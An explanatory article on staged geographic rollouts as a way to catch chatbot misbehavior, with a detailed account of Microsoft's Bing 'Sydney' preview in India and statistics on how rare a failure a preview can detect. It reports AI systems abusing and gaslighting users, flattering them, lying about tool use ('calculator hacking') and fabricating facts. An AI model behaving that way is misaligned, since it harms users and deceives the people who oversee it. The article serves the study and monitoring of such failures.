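# Staged geographic rollouts for catching misbehavior in conversational AI models

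## What a staged geographic rollout is

In a staged geographic rollout, a company releases new software, or a new version of existing software, in some countries before others. After each stage, the company decides whether to expand to more countries, stay where it is, or withdraw. When the software is a chatbot, the faults worth catching early include misbehavior, meaning outputs or actions that the developer has ruled out, such as abuse of the user, help with self-harm, or lies about the model's own work. A preview is an early stage in which a limited population uses the model while the company watches how it behaves. Microsoft previewed its Bing chatbot this way in India and Indonesia.

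The practice comes from ordinary web and app development. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a version designed at Uber. In its worked example, a new feature goes to 1% of an app's users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next four days. Until the last day, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as successful logins and crashes. If the new version does worse, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can return users to the old version, which is usually called a rollback.

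A geographic rollout stages a release by country rather than by percentage of users, and a company can combine the two. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a help page for Android developers, explains how to send an update to a random percentage of users and, optionally, limit it to chosen countries.

One of the three purposes of staging is to limit how many people a fault reaches. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it were released to everyone, 20% of all requests would fail, but releasing it to 5% of traffic reduces that to 1%. This protection lasts as long as the stage does, even if nobody is monitoring the release.

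A second purpose is to detect the fault, which does require someone to look for it. Detection also requires enough use for the fault to appear. This conflicts with the first purpose, because a preview small enough to spare nearly everyone may be too small to reveal a rare fault. A third purpose is to allow time for repair, but a gap between stages helps only if the developer can find the cause and fix it before the next stage begins. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no standard length for such gaps, and estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

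How much a withdrawal achieves depends on where the software runs. When a developer halts a staged update on Android, no further users receive it, but those who already have it stay on the new version. A chatbot usually runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer can route users back to the old version, as *Canary Release* (2014), a short guide to the technique, recommends. This stops new failures but doesn't help a user who has already followed bad advice.

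### Other kinds of staging

Several neighboring practices go by similar names, and evidence about one of them does not always carry over to another.

The method closest to a staged geographic rollout is the canary, in which a small share of live traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. If the company picks the share at random, both groups contain the same mix of countries and languages in the same week, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. Releasing by country loses this advantage. If Indonesia has the new model, Brazil has the old one, and Indonesian conversations go wrong more often, the new model may be worse, or Indonesians may be asking it for different things. Comparing Indonesia before and after the switch is a weak substitute, and Google warns against such before-and-after evaluation. A better remedy is to run a canary inside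 each preview country, with some users there still on the old model.

The two methods overlap in practice. *Canary Release* lists "a region or a specific location first" as one way to pick the early users, next to random samples and a company's own employees. But the choice affects what the company learns. A random 1% of world traffic includes every language, though very little of some. A preview in three countries gives a lot of evidence about those countries, but perhaps none about a language that nobody there speaks. Zhao and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem within one company's market. A feature that passes an experiment in a couple of cities may still fail when it reaches all the others, because the experiment under-represented the people who live there.

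An A/B test also splits users between two versions, but its purpose is to find out which version is better, whereas a rollout checks whether the new version has broken something. Zhao and colleagues describe an A/B test as having one fixed stage with a single analysis at the end, and a rollout as having several stages with continuous monitoring. Engineers disagree about how distinct the two are. Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, but *Canary Release* recommends keeping them separate, partly because an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance and a canary should finish in minutes or hours. A chatbot preview fits neither description well. Its purpose is to detect faults, like a canary's, but if the misbehavior is rare, it needs to run at least as long as an A/B test.

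People volunteer for an opt-in beta. Android developers can run one in a country where the finished product is not yet on sale, as Google's *Distribute app releases to specific countries* explains. Users in a staged Android update do not volunteer, and Google does not tell them they have received it. Volunteers for a chatbot beta are likely to be more curious and more technically confident than later users. Some will try to provoke the model, which raises the failure rate, and few may use it when in distress, which could hide the failures that matter most. A country preview with a waiting list is partly a beta, so its results have the same bias.

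"Staged release" has another meaning in AI research, where it refers to releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Spreading the release over nine months gave OpenAI time to study the smaller models before releasing the larger ones, and gave everyone else time to adapt. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but minimal evidence that anyone was misusing the models.

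OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model rather than by audience, so anyone in the world could download the smallest version in February. It watched mainly how people used the models, whereas developers previewing a chatbot also watch how the model behaves. OpenAI also could not undo a release, because a company cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. Even withholding weights can fail. According to Solaiman, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access to a version on its own servers. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) still uses the term in its older sense, for a sequence that starts with research papers, moves to hosted access and ends with the release of weights.

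A developer can also stage a rollout by trust, giving access first to organizations it has vetted. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. On September 3 it released the model to "a limited set of organizations", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with most paying customers to follow over the coming days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified the first group as members of the Daybreak Access program. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan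 did not get access, according to Geo News' *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Notebookcheck reported that the second stage, a day after the launch, brought Astra to Plus subscribers, but only in OpenAI's agent and coding products. In the ordinary chat window, they still had the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The most advanced cybersecurity functions stayed with a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore staged Astra by customer, product and capability, and the announced stages did not follow national borders.

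The order makes sense as a head start for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gave the same reason, saying that businesses would have time to address vulnerabilities. A day with selected organizations would give OpenAI very little chance to discover rare misbehavior. OpenAI relied on other means for that, including automated monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions during live use and stop activity that looks unauthorized. Those monitors run at every stage, so they don't depend on a slow expansion as a preview does.

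### Countries that wait for other reasons

Many products reach countries at different times for reasons unrelated to catching faults, such as legal disputes. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union when it launched elsewhere. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. The European Commission replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that the decision was Apple's alone. Whichever side is right, the dispute was over competition law and access to user data, and the delay was not a way to test the assistant's safety on users elsewhere first.

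Another reason to add users gradually is to see how the servers cope with real load, and *Canary Release* lists this among the method's benefits. For commercial reasons, a company may also start where it has a local partner or where it expects the most paying customers.

A map of the countries where a model has launched shows very little about safety. To treat the launch as a test, one would want to know which misbehavior the company was looking for, how it looked, and whether it had set a trigger, a rule written in advance that states which observation pauses or reverses the expansion. Without a trigger, the company will be deciding what counts as serious when stopping is most expensive. A launch staged for legal reasons can still yield useful evidence if somebody collects it, but the early countries may be poor guides to the later ones because they were chosen on legal grounds.

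### Whether small updates need staging

Developers revise a chatbot's model more often than they replace it, and there is a reasonable case against staging every revision. Most updates add little capability. If the previous version did not help anyone build a weapon, a slightly better one probably will not either, so releasing it gradually brings little benefit. The benefit is even smaller for a developer with thorough tests before launch and good monitoring after it. Staging also delays improvements, including safety fixes, for users in the regions that get the update last.

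The argument is fairly strong for dangerous capabilities but much weaker for misbehavior, because a model can change its manner without becoming more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a modest revision, yet it made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Conventional software offers some indirect evidence that small changes need caution. New code and new settings trigger most incidents at Google, and Zhao and colleagues count a configuration change of a few lines as a feature that deserves a staged rollout. Neither source deals with language models, whose behavior is harder to trace to a particular change, which is if anything a reason for more caution. This doesn't mean that every update must be released country by country. For a small change, a brief canary in all countries will often be better, since it takes less time and includes more languages.

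### What a preview counts

For example, a company might preview a new chatbot with 50,000 users in three countries. If each user holds 20 conversations over two weeks, the preview will produce one million conversations. If the product later attracts 50 million users who talk to it equally often, they will hold a billion conversations every two weeks. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would appear about once in the preview and about a thousand times every two weeks after the full launch.

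The failure rate is the share of cases in which a given misbehavior occurs, and it depends on whether a case is a turn, a conversation, or a user. A turn is a single reply by the model, a conversation is a connected series of turns, and a user may hold many conversations. Suppose that 100 of the million conversations held during the two weeks contain one abusive reply each, and that the average conversation has ten replies. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 conversations but 1 in 100,000 turns. If the 100 conversations belong to 100 different people, 1 user in 500 received an abusive reply. If they all belong to five people whose style of talking triggers the abuse, the figure is 1 user in 10,000.

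The best unit to count depends on the misbehavior. The turn works for an insult, which fits in a single reply. A model that gradually talks a user into a false belief may never produce a reply that looks alarming on its own, so the conversation is a better unit, or the user if the process takes many days. The company has to define its units before it counts anything, including whether a person who reopens yesterday's chat starts a new conversation.

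Because the same people use a model repeatedly, a million conversations also carry less information than a million separate users would. In ordinary app data, Zhao and colleagues found that a statistical test raised too many false alarms when it treated a user's actions on different days as independent, because those actions resemble one another. When the test accounted for the resemblance, the false-alarm rate fell below their 5% target. Their experiment units were users or devices, even where the metric was a click.

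A more basic difference between a chatbot and the software for which engineers developed these methods is that a chatbot can misbehave without any technical sign of failure. When a web service breaks, it usually produces a sign that a machine can read. For its example service, Google recommends monitoring the response code that the server attaches to each answer and the time the answer takes. A chatbot that tells a user to hurt himself does so in fluent sentences, at normal speed, with a code that reports success. Some users will complain, but a user whom the model has deceived about its work may not know there is anything to complain about.

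Even when software measures the right thing, an average can hide the cases that matter. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) gives the example of playback delays. Engineers consider a very long delay unacceptable even if it is rare, but a comparison of average delays can miss it. Misbehavior usually doesn't produce a number that software can record, as a delay does, so a grader, either a person or another model, has to read the conversations and label each one as a failure or not. Any failure rate from a preview therefore includes the grader's mistakes as well as the chatbot's.

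## The Bing chatbot preview in India and Indonesia

Microsoft tested a chatbot in India for about two years before launching its successor worldwide. Near the end of that period, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become abusive. The successor launched less than three months later and was abusive to other users in much the same way. The executive in charge said he had not heard of any such complaints.

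### The complaint and the launch

Microsoft began testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, according to a company statement quoted by Semafor. Until 2021 the company was also building separate bots for its various websites and services. It then moved toward a single bot code-named Sydney, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. In the summer of 2022 OpenAI showed Microsoft a new language model, and Microsoft began combining OpenAI's technology with Bing's search results. Some users later got the new Bing to call itself Sydney, so the name alone doesn't identify the model behind a given conversation.

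There is less evidence of testing in Indonesia than in India, and it comes mainly from Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, who wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried the bot in both countries. Digital Trends repeated this and placed the tests between November 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft named only India in its statements to reporters, although one of its executives spoke of "several markets".

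On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India started a support forum thread titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) gives the fullest account. The user, who posted as Deepa Gupta, wrote that the bot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot replied, "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you". It then called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Asked how to give feedback, it said it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior", according to a Bloomberg report in The Star.

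According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Gupta swore at the bot and grew more aggressive as the exchange went on, so a reader might have blamed the exchange on provocation. Another user was also unhappy, however, and wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The support agent who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about, and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

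Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers from more than 169 countries. Within days, some testers reported replies like those in the forum thread. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. After the first week, Microsoft reported that 77% of users approved of the service, but conceded that users could provoke the chatbot into replies outside its "designed tone".

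Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president for search and AI, blamed very long sessions, which he wrote could confuse the underlying model and lead to answers in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day, and soon raised both caps slightly. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems of this kind "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may well be true, but a user had already discovered the problem in a test Microsoft ran outside the lab. On February 20 Schmidt drew attention to the forum thread, which had been public for almost three months. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

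Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had by then written on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. In his first statement, he treated a year without complaints as evidence that the chatbot behaved well. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a complaint was to reach his team.

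### Detection as a chain

A preview prevents harm after launch only if a chain of five events holds from end to end:

1. The failure occurs during the preview.
2. Someone records it, whether a user, a grader or an automated monitor.
3. The record reaches the team responsible for the model.
4. The team recognizes it as a fault in the model.
5. The launch decision changes, for example through a delay, a repair or a new restriction.

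The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links held. Because no probability is greater than one, the whole chain can't be more likely to hold than its weakest link.

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a preview produces an average of five abusive conversations, which gives a 99% chance of at least one. About one in seven affected users complains on a forum, so the chance of at least one complaint is roughly 50%. The chance that anybody passes forum posts to the team is 20%. If a complaint reaches the team, it has a 50% chance of recognizing the fault, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that the launch plan changes.

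| Link | Original preview | Ten times the users | Original preview, forum monitored | Ten times the users, forum monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Someone records it | 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Record reaches the team | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Team recognizes it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Launch decision changes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Whole chain** | **2.5%** | **5%** | **11%** | **22%** |

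With ten times as many users, the preview is almost certain to produce both the failure and a complaint, but the chance that it changes the launch rises only from 2.5% to 5%, and adding more users can't raise it further. Assigning someone to read the forum raises the chance to 11% with the original number of users. Extra users then become worth adding, because their complaints reach the team. Once the team hears about them, fifty abusive conversations would probably also be easier to recognize as a pattern than five, which the table doesn't account for.

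The example assumes that all complaints get lost for the same reason, which is that nobody on the team's side is reading the forum. If each complaint instead had an independent 20% chance of getting through, perhaps because different agents handled them, more users would help a great deal. The larger preview would produce about seven complaints, with a 79% chance that at least one reached the team. A company therefore needs to know whether its complaints get lost independently or for a shared reason.

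If Parakhin's preview resembled the first column, the absence of complaints was weak evidence that the model was behaving well. A complaint would reach the team only about 10% of the time even when the fault was present. Someone who began with a 50% suspicion that the model was abusive, and then heard no complaints, should therefore lower it only to 47%. In the preview with ten times the users and a monitored forum, hearing no complaints would justify lowering it to 9%.

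A company can also add channels between users and the team, so that a complaint missed in one may arrive through another. It might have graders read a sample of conversations, put a report button in the chat window, or brief its support staff. After the February launch, Microsoft had a channel it had not needed to build, because journalists were using the chatbot and publishing its replies.

### Which links failed

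The failure almost certainly occurred. Mollman could not confirm that the replies in the thread were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when he asked. But Gupta posted them before ChatGPT existed and more than two months before the new Bing's public launch, so they can't have imitated the February stories. Willison found the same arguing and gaslighting in them that users encountered after the launch. At least two users also recorded the failure in written complaints.

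The support agent's reply is the clearest sign of a break between users and the chatbot's developers. The agent had to ask whether a complaint about Sidney concerned Bing, so they probably did not know that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing and could not be expected to forward the complaint to the people who built it. Secrecy may have contributed. Semafor notes that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test when it launched the new Bing, and it may not have told its support staff about the test either.

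Parakhin's later acknowledgment suggests a different failure. If his team missed cases "in their analysis", it must have analyzed something from the preview, and that material may have included the abusive conversations. The team would then have received the records but failed to recognize the abuse. Fixing that would require better graders or a clearer definition of what they are looking for, whereas complaints that never arrive require someone to collect them.

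Bloomberg's report is hard to reconcile with either version. It opens by stating that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November, which would mean that someone at the company knew about them well before the launch. The spokesperson quoted in the same report said only that insights from the earlier tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing, and didn't mention abuse. One group at Microsoft may have known of the replies while Parakhin did not, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

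The support forum complaint probably would not have delayed the launch even if the right people had read it, since a warning from the model's maker did not. OpenAI told Microsoft before the launch that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which describes the same reporting, says OpenAI cautioned that reducing such responses might take time.

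But Microsoft could also have launched with the cap of five turns per session, which it introduced within days once the press coverage began. OpenAI's warning was general, but the forum thread contained a specific conversation that began with a comparison to a robot and got worse as the argument continued. A team that had studied it might have thought of limiting conversation length.

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behavior or negligent in releasing it. Semafor's reporter wrote that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about the general risk, because chatbots were already known to go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had withdrawn its own Twitter bot, Tay, in 2016 after less than 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Her criticism seems right, because after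 Tay the company had good reason to search the preview for abusive conversations and not rely on user complaints, which are a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and the safety board

A separate controversy concerns which model Microsoft tested in India and who had approved it. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models above certain capability levels. In a 2023 document on its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that these reviews take place before a model's first release or its use in a product, and that the two companies had reviewed models including GPT-4.

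In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's allegation that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India in 2022, before the safety board approved it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

Microsoft first confirmed the test between early June and August 8, 2024. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated August 8, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, referred to "Microsoft's admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. For the denial and the reversal, they cited the *Times* article, which first appeared on June 4, 2024. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the confirmation after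 April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI. Microsoft may have repeated the confirmation in 2026.

According to Madhyamam Online's summary of reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Altman did not mention it at a meeting of OpenAI's board, and one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time, which is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Some of its staff may have known about the test without the directors knowing.

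The two accounts also differ on who was responsible. Warren and Trahan presented the test as evidence that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety, and asked Altman whether the company had since changed its review process. In the *New Yorker* account, Microsoft decided to go ahead. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 is consistent with both accounts, because the review could have taken place between the Indian test and the worldwide launch.

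Skipping a review weakens the safeguards at the start of a preview and the reporting of findings at the end. A board that must approve a preview can require the company to report what it found before expanding. If the preview begins without the board, the people with authority to stop the launch may not know there are findings to ask for.

Nobody has publicly established whether GPT-4 was the model that insulted Gupta. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models", which suggests that the model was not GPT-4, but the company had also tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, the year of Gupta's complaint. If it was GPT-4, the preview exposed the fault in a version of the model Microsoft later launched, and the company had close to direct evidence of how the launched chatbot would behave. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have expected the new one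 to behave differently, and the resemblance between the two sets of replies would need another explanation, such as similar instructions or training.

### What remains unknown

Microsoft has not disclosed how many people used the chatbot in India or Indonesia, so the complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Two complaints from a thousand conversations would point to a serious fault, but two from ten million might mean either that the chatbot was very rarely abusive or that very few users who encountered abuse reported it on the forum. It is also unclear whether graders read any of the conversations, which languages the users wrote in, and whether Microsoft had decided in advance what would make it pause the launch.

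The typical length of a conversation would be especially useful to know. If Ribas was right that very long sessions brought out the hostile tone, the number of long conversations determined how many chances there were to see it during the preview. People who use a search engine mostly leave once they have an answer. If the Indian users did the same, a year of testing in several markets could have included very few conversations like Gupta's. The testers who arrived in February had read that the chatbot was something new, and many kept talking to see what it would do.

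## How rare a failure a preview can detect

For a preview to prevent harm, the failure must first occur while the company is watching. How likely that is depends on the failure rate, p, and the number of conversations, n. Suppose for now that conversations are independent, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. A single conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

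1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718. The product np is the expected number of failures, and the chance of seeing any given number of failures depends almost entirely on np.

| Expected failures | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 3 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 8% | under 0.1% |
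| 3 | 95% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

In the hypothetical preview, 50,000 users hold one million conversations. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would be expected to appear once, and has a 63% chance of appearing at all. The company has that same chance of seeing it only if graders read every conversation. If they read a random 1%, or 10,000 conversations, the 63% chance applies instead to a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. After the full launch, with a billion conversations every two weeks, that failure would occur about 100,000 times in each period. The one-in-a-million failure would have only a 1% chance of appearing among the graded conversations, and doubling the number of users wouldn't change that if graders still read 10,000.

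### When graders find nothing

If graders find no failures, the same formula gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 2.996/n. Rounding up gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at 3/n after zero failures in n conversations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

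Ten thousand clean conversations are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures every two weeks after launch. A million clean conversations would lower that limit to 3,000 failures. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

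The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for any one group of users. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to age and sex groups separately, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 5% of the preview's conversations are in a minority language, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 500 of them. If none of those 500 contains a failure, the failure rate in that language could still be as high as 0.6%.

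In the rule of three, n counts only conversations that somebody examined. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was and how many patients were studied for how long. Parakhin did not give this information when he reported no complaints about Sydney.

A clean result is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far 520 clean trials should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Someone who initially sees a 50% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 should lower that to 7% after the clean trials. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability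 of the higher rate should fall only from 50% to 43%.

Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, arguing that a few hundred trials can settle questions about common failures. Shifting the odds tenfold from a failure rate of 1 in 100 toward half that rate takes 458 clean trials. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 46,000, more than four times the 10,000 conversations graders read in the hypothetical preview. If graders began with a 50% probability that the rate was 1 in 10,000 rather than half that, those 10,000 clean conversations would lower it only to 38%.

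### Why one sighting is rarely enough

Medicine has a longer history of monitoring limited populations for rare harms. WHO's *Practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines* says that monitoring 3,000 patients gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000. It still recommends monitoring 10,000, because a meaningful assessment usually takes at least three cases. The chance of seeing that many is only 58% with 3,000 patients and reaches 95% with about 6,300.

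Observing a failure once leaves its true rate very uncertain. If a preview finds one failure in a million graded conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. The one failure may also be a grading error.

Even a real failure may not mean that the new model is worse. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to investigating suspected drug reactions, recommends calculating how often the observed number of cases would arise by chance at the background rate.

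For a chatbot, the background rate is the old model's failure rate. If the old model is abusive in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, 100,000 graded conversations with an equally abusive new model should contain about five cases. Finding only one would suggest an improvement.

A single severe case can justify action, and WHO adds that one serious event can be clinically significant. Unlike a doctor, a chatbot developer can also run the same conversation again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own failure probability, which developers can estimate by running the prompt repeatedly. If the model turns abusive in 30 of 100 reruns, the fault is real and engineers can study it. The reruns don't show how often users start such conversations, so the failure rate in actual use remains as uncertain as before.

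### OpenAI's threshold for new behaviors

OpenAI had to decide how many sightings to require when it looked for unfamiliar misbehavior in GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate. They tested this by auditing about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after the release.

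They calculated the rate from three choices:

- They assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample.
- They allowed for up to ten new behaviors.
- They accepted a 5% chance that any behavior at or above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times. Divided among ten behaviors, this leaves 0.5% for each.

The threshold is the rate at which a behavior would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. At that rate, the expected count is about 20 in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three gives a much lower figure for the same sample, mostly because it does not require ten sightings.

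| Requirement | Expected count needed | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sighting, 1 possible behavior | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 sighting, 10 possible behaviors | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 sightings, 1 possible behavior | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 sightings, 10 possible behaviors | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The audit found no new behavior, but how much this shows depends on whether the auditors would have noticed any behavior that appeared ten times. The evidence that they would have comes from a retrospective test on an earlier model, GPT-5.1. In that test, the audit identified "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behavior.

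The graders labeled only one reply per conversation, so these rates are per assistant turn. If a conversation has ten replies and failures rarely occur twice in the same conversation, a behavior just below the threshold could affect about 1 conversation in 3,500.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a lower limit of 1 in 200,000 messages for what the company could expect to measure by replaying old conversations to a new model. The limits differ partly because a developer who already has a grader for a behavior can measure it from a few cases, whereas noticing an unfamiliar behavior may take many.

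### Which failures are within reach

Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 20 known ways. The table combines six of their rates with the formula above.

| Behavior | Rate per 100,000 turns | Chance of at least 1 in 10,000 graded turns | Graded turns for a 95% chance of 10 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | over 99.9% | 4,900 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | over 99.9% | 7,600 |
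| Harassment | 63.4 | 99.8% | 25,000 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 80% | 99,000 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 41% | 302,000 |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm | 3.7 | 31% | 424,000 |

A small preview can easily detect a model that lies about its tools as often as GPT-5.4 did. It can also detect harassment, with about six cases expected in 10,000 graded replies. That category covers abusive or threatening content aimed at any person or group, so insults aimed at the user, like those Gupta received, may be much rarer.

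Unsafe help with self-harm is harder to find. At GPT-5.4's rate, the hypothetical preview's ten million replies would contain about 370 cases, but graders who read 10,000 of those replies would most likely see none. Grading more replies would therefore help more than running a larger preview.

The rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who did not let it use their data to improve models. Someone in distress may well prefer a temporary chat, so the true self-harm rate could be higher than 3.7.

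### Comparing two versions

A company that replaces one model with another usually wants to know whether failures have become more common, which takes far more data than seeing a failure once. Suppose the old model fails in 5 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 10. The company runs both at the same time, as in a canary, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good, and uses a one-sided test because it is looking only for a rise. It then needs roughly 360,000 graded conversations from each model.

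With 360,000 conversations per arm, the company should expect 18 failures from the old model and 36 from the new one. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is about √(18 + 36), or 7.3. To keep false alarms at 5%, the company must ignore any difference below about 1.645 standard deviations, which is 12 failures. The expected difference of 18 is about 0.8 standard deviations above that cutoff, so the observed difference exceeds it about 80% of the time.

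StatTools, a collection of online statistical calculators, lists the sample sizes needed to compare two rates under three methods. Its tables start at higher rates than those of interest here, but the required sample grows in proportion as both rates fall, so the tables can be scaled to lower rates. Detecting a large rise takes a much smaller sample than detecting a small one.

| Rise in failures per 100,000 | Graded conversations per arm |
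|---|---|
| 5 to 7.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 million |
| 5 to 10 | 343,000 to 393,000 |
| 5 to 15 | 102,000 to 135,000 |
| 5 to 25 | 32,000 to 49,000 |

By contrast, 30,000 conversations with the new model would give a 95% chance of seeing a 10-per-100,000 failure at least once. Kaur finds a similar gap at higher failure rates. At a rate of 1%, 299 trials give a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but detecting a fall to 0.5% takes about 3,700 trials per model. None of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined reached an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and the largest, with 2,100 items, had a 59% chance.

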